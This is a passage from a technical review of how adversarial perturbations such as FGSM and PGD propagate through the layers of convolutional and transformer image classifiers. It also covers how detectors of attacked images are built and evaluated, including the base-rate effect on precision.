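A distance summarizes the change in a layer as one number, while feature maps show where the change lies. Xie and colleagues used PGD at ε = 16 to attack a ResNet-50 trained on clean ImageNet photographs, then compared clean and attacked feature maps from a block in the middle of the network. In one example, the attack made the network classify a photograph of a digital clock as a "space heater". The clean map was active mainly around meaningful content, but the attacked map was also active across the background. Their other examples look similar.

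Xie and colleagues conclude that these extra activations overwhelm the true signal and explain the wrong label. Their pictures don't fully support this conclusion. They show only a handful of maps, with no random-noise version for comparison, and the first-layer calculations showed that any kind of noise easily speckles a flat region. The conclusion also depends on their stated assumption that a strong activation means the network has detected something meaningful there.

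They also admit that this feature noise is easy to see but difficult to measure. The size of a network's activations depends on its design and training, and even adding one block and retraining tends to rescale all of them. Raw distances from different networks therefore can't be compared.

They tested the idea indirectly, by building networks that smooth their own feature maps. Their best denoising block replaces each position's features with a weighted average over all positions, giving more weight to positions with similar features. It then passes the result through a 1×1 convolution and adds it to the original features to preserve useful detail. They added four of these blocks to a ResNet-152 and trained it on PGD images. The accuracies below are for attacks at ε = 16 that push the image toward a random wrong class.

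| Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | 62.32% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| With four denoising blocks | 65.30% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

Xie and colleagues also tried blocks with the 1×1 convolution but no smoothing. Every version with smoothing, even a plain average over a 3×3 window, beat these under PGD, so the gain of 3.2 points under the 10-step attack did not come only from the added parameters.

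But accuracy on clean images rose by 3.0 points, almost as much. The original network kept 84% of its clean accuracy under 10-step PGD, and the new one kept 85%. Most of the improvement could therefore come from the new blocks making adversarially trained networks better classifiers in general, and only a small part from removing the attack's noise. With 2,000 steps the figures were 63% and 65%, which supports the noise-removal explanation slightly more. In networks trained only on clean images, the blocks did not significantly change clean accuracy, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign that the blocks help specifically when there is adversarial noise to remove.

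### From panda to monkey

*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which the altered activations in the later layers seem to have had definite content, rather than being the meaningless activity that the word "noise" suggests. The paper presents a visual tool that finds an image's datapath, a small set of units sufficient to preserve the network's prediction, and compares the datapaths of different images. An expert in adversarial attacks used the tool to study a photograph of a panda's head that ResNet-101 classified as a guenon, a kind of monkey, after a momentum version of iterative FGSM had altered it.

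The expert worked backwards from the layers where the clean and attacked pandas differed clearly. One feature map there usually responded to round black shapes like a panda's ear or eye. It was active over the ear in the clean image but not in the attacked one. The tool then ranked earlier feature maps by their estimated contribution to that difference. The top-ranked map detects boundaries between black and white, and it had failed to detect the outline of the ear. Tracing back from two deeper layers led to the same map.

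That explains why the label "panda" was lost, but not why "monkey" replaced it. In a deep layer, a feature map that responds to monkeys was active near the top right corner of the attacked image. The expert traced this activity back to a map for monkey faces, and from there to an earlier map for animal eyes, which had responded to a small eye-like spot in that corner. Next to the spot was a dark strip with lighter patches on either side, which looked a little like a nose between two cheeks. The strip was also in the clean photograph, but the face map had not responded to it there. The expert's interpretation was that the perturbation added the eye and the strip then completed the face.

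The same expert found a similar pattern in an image of a cannon that the network classified as a racket after the attack. The network failed to detect the shafts of the cannon's wheel and then the wheel itself. Streaks on the ground also activated a feature map for nets, and the gun mount activated one for the throat of a racket.

These accounts show how a small error in an early layer could grow by causing further errors. But a single expert chose both images and judged by eye what each feature map detects. The contributions are estimates from an optimisation, and nobody tested whether restoring the boundary map to its clean values would bring back the "panda" label. Such cases also seem uncommon. Cao and colleagues searched for datapaths that moved steadily away from the original class and towards the wrong one through each of the last eight layers. Across 100 classes, they found this pattern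 for only about 4% of the misclassified images when they compared each one with the most similar image of the wrong class.

Changing activations directly is a better way to test what causes the network to fail. *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations* (2024) perturbs small sets of channels and compares how often the network then fails. It reports that certain channels in the shallow layers may be among the main causes of failure, which fits the expert's account of the boundary map.

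### Convolutional networks in recent studies

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating the early comparisons in *A Few Large Shifts*. They tested four networks on each of three datasets, with FGSM among the attacks. For each layer, they averaged the squared change over the activations to get $d_k$, then calculated the growth factor from one layer to the next, roughly $d_{k+1}/d_k$. They also measured growth under harmless changes (random crops, horizontal flips and random noise). For each step between layers, they set a limit at the average harmless growth plus three standard deviations.

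On average, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more steps, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered images. The share was 93.9% for FGSM. These results confirm, on far more images and networks, the main part of Liao and colleagues' finding that the changes made by an attack grow inside a network in a way that ordinary changes do not.

The growth was uneven, however. The largest factor made up 70% of the sum of all the factors on average, and between 51% and 90% in individual networks. The step where it most often occurred depended on the images and the design:

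| Images | ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | VGG-11 and VGG-13 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Last features to logits | Last features to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | Third to fourth residual stage | Fourth to fifth convolutional stage |
| ImageNet | Third to fourth residual stage | Image to first convolutional stage |

The CIFAR-10 row resembles the jump that Yoon and colleagues found. In the CIFAR-100 row, the change grows most late in the convolutional layers, while in the two VGG networks on ImageNet it grows most at the start. So neither early study's pattern holds for convolutional networks in general.

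The locations need some caution because averaging the squared change corrects for the number of activations but not for their size. In the invented network, $d_k$ would be 0.0025, 0.0025, 0.0016 and then 4, so the largest factor would fall at the logits by a wide margin, although the relative level only doubles there. The comparison with harmless changes is safer because both kinds of change pass through the same layers. The 70% figure also overstates how concentrated the growth is, because it adds factors that multiply. If one step multiplies the change by 10 and three others each double it, the largest factor is 62.5% of the sum, but the other three together enlarge the change eightfold.

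*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) uses cosine similarity to compare the direction of each image's features in a ResNet-20 with that of the average features of its correct class. For clean images, the similarity rises gradually from layer to layer, but attacked images deviate from this pattern.

### Vision transformers

Islam and colleagues also tracked the class token in ViT-base, which has twelve blocks, numbered 0 to 11. The class token is an extra list of numbers that gathers information from all the patches, and the network uses it to compute its answer. The attack changed little in the first three blocks. The token's similarity to its clean version then declined gradually in blocks 3 to 8 and fell sharply in blocks 9 to 11, while its similarity to the unrelated target image rose.

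Some of this change was inevitable, because the attack aimed for a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the target's final representation. Its build-up over several blocks, which Liao and colleagues had also found in Inception v3, is more informative. The change was also uneven within each block: the outputs of the small fully connected network diverged earlier and more than those of most other parts. The block's total output stayed more similar to the clean version, because a shortcut adds the block's input to the result of these calculations. A layer-by-layer graph for a transformer can therefore look steep or gentle depending on which of these outputs it shows.

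Another complication in large transformers is massive activations, a few values far larger than all the rest. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) compares one clean image with its attacked version in three large transformers and finds that the attack changed the largest activations, making huge values much smaller in two of the models.

A few such values can determine the relative level. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a layer has 999 activations of size 1 and one of size 200. One attack changes each small activation by 1, and another halves the large one.

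| Change | Level from absolute values | Level from Euclidean lengths |
|---|---|---|
| All 999 small activations change by 1 | 83% | 16% |
| The large activation falls from 200 to 100 | 8% | 49% |

The two versions of the measure differ on which attack had the larger effect. For large transformers, it is therefore worth checking the largest activations separately before interpreting the curve.

### Comparing one network with another

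*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) partly addresses Xie and colleagues' difficulty with comparing networks. It divides the distance an image moves under attack by the typical distance between two clean images in the same network. A score of 0.4 means that the attack moved the image 40% as far as the typical distance between two clean digits, regardless of the size of the network's activations.

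They trained 48 small, fully connected networks on MNIST and examined the last layer before the logits. Some networks trained on FGSM images. Others trained on images from a weaker attack, which scales the gradient so that only the pixel with the steepest slope moves by the full ε. At the largest ε, under FGSM, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy lost | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
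| On scaled-gradient images | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| On FGSM images | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

Ismalej and colleagues stress that accuracy and displacement can rank the same defences in opposite orders, as happened when they tested each network only against the attack it had trained on. The networks trained on scaled-gradient images then lost the least accuracy, mainly because that attack was so mild. At the same ε, it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 23.2 for FGSM. When every network is tested against FGSM, as in the table, both measures give the same order.

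The displacement and the loss of accuracy still do not shrink by the same proportion. Training on scaled-gradient images reduced the displacement by 28% but the loss of accuracy by only 16%. The displacements come from a three-dimensional summary of the layer that deliberately links each attacked image to its clean version, so their exact sizes depend on that method. Even with a perfect measure of distance, the proportions need not match, because an image is misclassified only when it crosses a boundary, and a defence can shorten the move without keeping the image on the right side.

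## Using heatmaps and activations to detect an attacked image

Every comparison so far has used the clean image as a reference. Someone running a classifier receives only one version of each image, so a detector must compare that version with what is normal for clean images in general. This is harder because clean images vary widely. A photograph of a busy street produces larger first-layer activations than one of a clear sky, whether or not it has been attacked.

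Most detectors reduce the image to one score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold by running clean images through the detector and choosing the value that, for example, 5% of them exceed. That 5% is the false-alarm rate, and the detection rate is the share of attacked images above the same threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises the detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

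### The entropy of a saliency map

At a 2019 workshop, Yap, Xu and Prabhu, in *On Detecting Adversarial Inputs with Entropy of Saliency Maps*, proposed a score that takes one backward pass. They had noticed that saliency maps of clean images concentrate on the main subject, while those of attacked images look more scattered. To measure this, they compute a saliency map and then its Shannon entropy,

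$$Q = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the map's pixels that have the value $i$. A map of four pixels with the values 5, 1, 1 and 1 has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If all four values differ, the entropy is 2 bits.

They tested SqueezeNet on the ImageNet validation set and report the average entropy for each kind of image:

| Images | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 15.27 |
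| Targeted gradient attack | 15.46 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 15.50 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 15.51 |

The averages move in the expected direction, but they don't give a detection rate, because that depends on how much the entropy varies between images. Suppose the entropy follows a bell curve with the same spread for clean and attacked images. If the standard deviation is 0.05, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch almost every FGSM image at ε = 0.1. If it is 0.15, a threshold with the same false-alarm rate would catch fewer than half. Yap and colleagues report neither the spread nor a threshold. They suggest treating the images with lower entropy as the clean ones, but without a threshold, this works only for someone who has both the clean and attacked versions of an image.

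The score is also an odd measure of scatter, because rearranging a map's pixels leaves its entropy unchanged. It therefore cannot show whether the bright pixels form a compact region. A 224×224 map has 50,176 pixels, so its entropy is at most 15.61 bits. If the maps were that size, clean images were already close to the limit. The method also needs a noise control, because a perturbation with random signs can by itself rearrange the brightest pixels of a saliency map. The reported averages do not include one.

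A classifier trained on saliency maps uses more of their content than a single number such as entropy does. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (2018) reports that such a classifier, tested on attacks including FGSM, was 100% accurate on MNIST and over 90% accurate on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. Saliency maps can therefore contain enough information to identify attacked images, even if their entropy is a poor summary.

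### Weight on the low-variance components

In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) detect attacked images without a heatmap or access to the classifier. They use principal component analysis, which ranks directions in pixel space, called components, by how much the training images vary along them. For photographs, the first components are broad patterns of light and dark, and the last are fine patterns that real images barely contain.

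The detector works as follows:

1. Compute the mean μ of the training images and their principal components, with the variance along each.
2. Subtract μ from the new image and find its coefficient along each component.
3. Divide each coefficient by the standard deviation of the training images along that component. This step is called whitening.
4. Take the variance of the last whitened coefficients as the score.

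With the components as the columns of $U$ and their variances on the diagonal of Σ, steps 2 and 3 are

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,U^{\top}(x-\mu).$$

For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, the score uses the coefficients from the 2,500th onwards. For MNIST it starts at the 700th of 784.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used FGSM with a step of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale to push images toward a random class. They kept only the images that the classifier then assigned to that class with a probability above 50%. They also tested an iterative attack with steps of 1.

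| Images | AUC, FGSM | AUC, iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Every FGSM image scored more than ten standard deviations from the clean average, and on MNIST the distance was over ten billion standard deviations. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, traced the MNIST signal to the borders of the images. Border pixels are black in nearly every digit, so the last components consist mostly of those pixels and have almost no variance. An attack that brightens the border even slightly therefore produces an enormous whitened coefficient. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean images and those from their own attack. Their attack searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so this result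 is compatible with the perfect score for FGSM at 10 steps, but it shows that the signal is not present in all adversarial images.

The perfect score probably has little to do with the direction of the perturbation. If every pixel value changes by ε with a random sign, the coefficient along any component of length 1 changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of ε. An ε of 10 steps is 0.039 on the 0–1 scale. If clean images have a standard deviation of 0.002 along a component (an invented figure), whitening turns 0.039 into nearly 20 standard deviations, and the variance of the whitened coefficient rises from about 1 to about 385. The detector should therefore flag harmless noise of the same size almost as readily as FGSM.

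### Activations projected onto a layer's own directions

A master's thesis from the University of Bologna applies a similar idea inside the network. Rezaei (2026), in *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, takes the directions from a layer's weights instead of the training images. Singular value decomposition writes the layer's weight matrix as

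$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in the layer's input, and the singular values in Σ give the strength with which the layer passes each one on. The detector lists the activations that enter the layer as a vector $a$, computes $\alpha = V^{\top}a$, and adds up the squares of the last 100 coefficients:

$$E_{\text{tail}} = \sum_{i=d-99}^{d} \alpha_i^2.$$

A high tail energy means that much of the activation lies in directions the layer barely responds to. Rezaei flags an image if its tail energy exceeds a threshold set on clean images.

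The thesis tests the four attacks in AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, but not FGSM. The AUC for an ordinarily trained network with 28 layers depended heavily on the layer and the attack:

| Layer | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.6% | 59.2% | 50.1% | 62.8% |
| 6 | 83.8% | 94.9% | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| 7 | 88.7% | 96.1% | 53.5% | 55.3% |
| 28 | 100.0% | 43.0% | 31.1% | 27.7% |

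The last layer separates one attack perfectly, but for the other three, attacked images tend to have less tail energy than clean ones. Rezaei therefore uses layer 7, and layer 18 in a larger network with 70 layers. Both PGD attacks had fooled the undefended networks every time, so the drop in their success after flagging gives the detection rate:

| Network | False-alarm target | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, targeted DLR |
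|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers | 1% | 11.7% | 38.5% |
| 28 layers | 2% | 20.8% | 54.5% |
| 70 layers | 1% | 13.9% | 75.2% |
| 70 layers | 2% | 24.6% | 86.0% |

For the smaller network, the detector had an AUC of 96.1% but caught only 38.5% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. AUC averages over all thresholds, including those with unacceptably many false alarms. Against FAB and Square Attack, the detector caught only about 2% of the images at a false-alarm rate of 2%, no better than flagging images at random.

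The signal disappeared in an adversarially trained network, where the tail energies of clean and attacked images overlapped at every layer Rezaei examined. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also found that methods for detecting attacks on undefended networks fail on adversarially trained ones. Detection results from an undefended network may therefore not hold for an adversarially trained one.

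### Which layers separate FGSM images

A detector can identify an FGSM attack of around 8 brightness steps (out of 255) from the input image alone. *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) split each CIFAR-10 image into spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform and trained a linear classifier on the strength of each frequency. At ε = 0.03, or about 8 steps, the classifier separated clean images from successful FGSM attacks on VGG-16 with an AUC of 99.7%.

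They then used feature maps from different depths. For the basic iterative method (BIM), a repeated version of FGSM, the AUC was 97.5% using the image and first layer, and reached 99.7% by layers 6 to 9 of 45. The AUC for FGSM peaked even earlier. DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest class boundary and so makes smaller changes, was hard to detect from the early layers, where the AUC was 62.1%, and the AUC reached 94.8% only in the last layers.

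Some other methods detect FGSM best at different layers. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein and colleagues attached a small detector network at several depths of a CIFAR-10 ResNet and trained it on clean and attacked images. For FGSM, the detector worked best at a middle position, where the features were more abstract but the maps still had their full resolution. *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (2020) uses gradient directions at each layer, and FGSM images became reasonably separable from clean ones only after the fifth residual block. *AdvCheck* (2023) trains its detector on gradients at a chosen layer and caught over 95% of FGSM images whichever layer it used.

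The best layer therefore depends on the score as well as the attack. Early layers are enough to detect FGSM at a moderate ε if a trained detector can combine many measurements. This fits Gorton and Lewis's finding that FGSM activates hardly any extra features in the last stage. Middle layers work better at a smaller ε, since Metzen and colleagues used only 1 to 4 steps. But FGSM changes the first layer about as much as random noise does, so a detector that uses early layers may have learned to recognise noise in general.

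### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is attacked, and a detector flags 95% of attacked images and 5% of clean ones. Out of a million images, 1,000 are attacked and 999,000 are clean. The detector flags 950 attacked images and 49,950 clean ones, so only 1.9% of the images it flags are attacked.

This share is called precision. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), on detecting AI-generated images, gives the general formula. With π for the share of images that are attacked,

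$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi)\times\text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

| Attacked share | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16.1% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% | 48.7% |

Ignoring the rarity of attacks is known as the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Stefan Axelsson with raising the problem for intrusion detection in 2000. The fallacy is easy to miss because experiments usually contain as many attacked images as clean ones. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sensibly sets its threshold at 2% false alarms on clean images, but reports precision on a test set that is half attacked. The AUC doesn't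 reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on the share of attacks, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out.

For Rezaei's larger network, if 1 image in 1,000 came from the targeted DLR attack, changing the threshold to raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% would catch another 11% of the attacks but lower the precision from 7.0% to 4.1%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends comparing detectors only at false-alarm rates that people could handle in practice and relating those rates to the number of harmless cases.

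Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. Yun and colleagues set a threshold for 5% false alarms on 5,000 clean images and got 5.58% on another 5,000. A threshold for 0.1% should produce only about five false alarms in 5,000 images, and chance could easily make that three or eight.

False alarms matter less if flagged images still get classified. Rezaei also tried sending flagged images to an adversarially trained network instead of rejecting them. With a threshold that flagged 26.9% of clean images, the 28-layer pair matched the robust network's clean accuracy of 72.57%. The targeted DLR attack succeeded on 17.9% of images against the pair and 46.6% against the robust network alone. FAB and Square Attack did better against the pair than against the robust network alone, because most of their images weren't flagged and so never reached the robust network.

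### Tests that a detector should pass

A detector trained on FGSM images may learn features specific to FGSM. Metzen and colleagues tested this with ten ImageNet classes and equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Their FGSM-trained detector classified 89% of images correctly when the attack was FGSM and 84% when it was an iterative version with the same kind of limit on the size of the change. Accuracy was only 66% for an iterative attack with a Euclidean limit and 61% for the Euclidean version of DeepFool.

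Training a detector on a stronger attack doesn't always help it detect a weaker one. Harder and colleagues tested an older detector that measures how far an image's activations lie from the nearest class average, allowing for their usual spread. Its AUC on FGSM images was 98.8% when trained on FGSM but only 20.0% when trained on BIM, so after BIM training it usually rated clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. Their own detector, which uses the input's frequencies, scored 99.8% in the same test.

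A fair test of whether a detector can catch unseen attacks uses different attacks for training and testing. *FeatureLens* (2025) does this with four attacks, including FGSM. *NeuroTrace* (2026) explains why it is not enough to train on a mixture of attacks and then test on each one: the detector has already seen examples of them all. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), detectors trained on fast-gradient and PGD images were tested on four other attacks. The paper's own method caught 98–100% of the attacked images, while one comparison method caught 51% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

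A detector needs to be tested separately at small values of ε. Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained at a large ε worked poorly at a small one, while those trained at a small ε worked reasonably well at a large one. It also helps to report the classifier's accuracy at each ε, because missing perturbations does little harm if they rarely change the label.

The test set should also include clean images with ordinary noise, blur or compression. For FGSM, the random-sign control at the same ε most directly tests whether a detector responds to an attack or to any speckle. Compression can be a worse problem than noise. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) harmlessly altered 20 real images and compared the results with its detector's typical pattern for attacked images. Noise and blur gave a cosine similarity below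 0.70, but saving the images as JPEGs gave more than 0.92. On a test set of 24,404 images, real photographs saved as low-quality JPEGs almost always caused false alarms. An attack detector with this fault would flag a large proportion of the ordinary pictures people share online.

Detectors that work on FGSM have often failed against attackers who take the detector into account, as Carlini and Wagner found for ten published methods. Recent detectors catch more of these attacks but still miss some. *Learning to Verify* (2026) trained a detector on such attacks and set its threshold at 5% false alarms. In one PGD test, 53.8% of the attacks still got past it, compared with 99.8% without that training.
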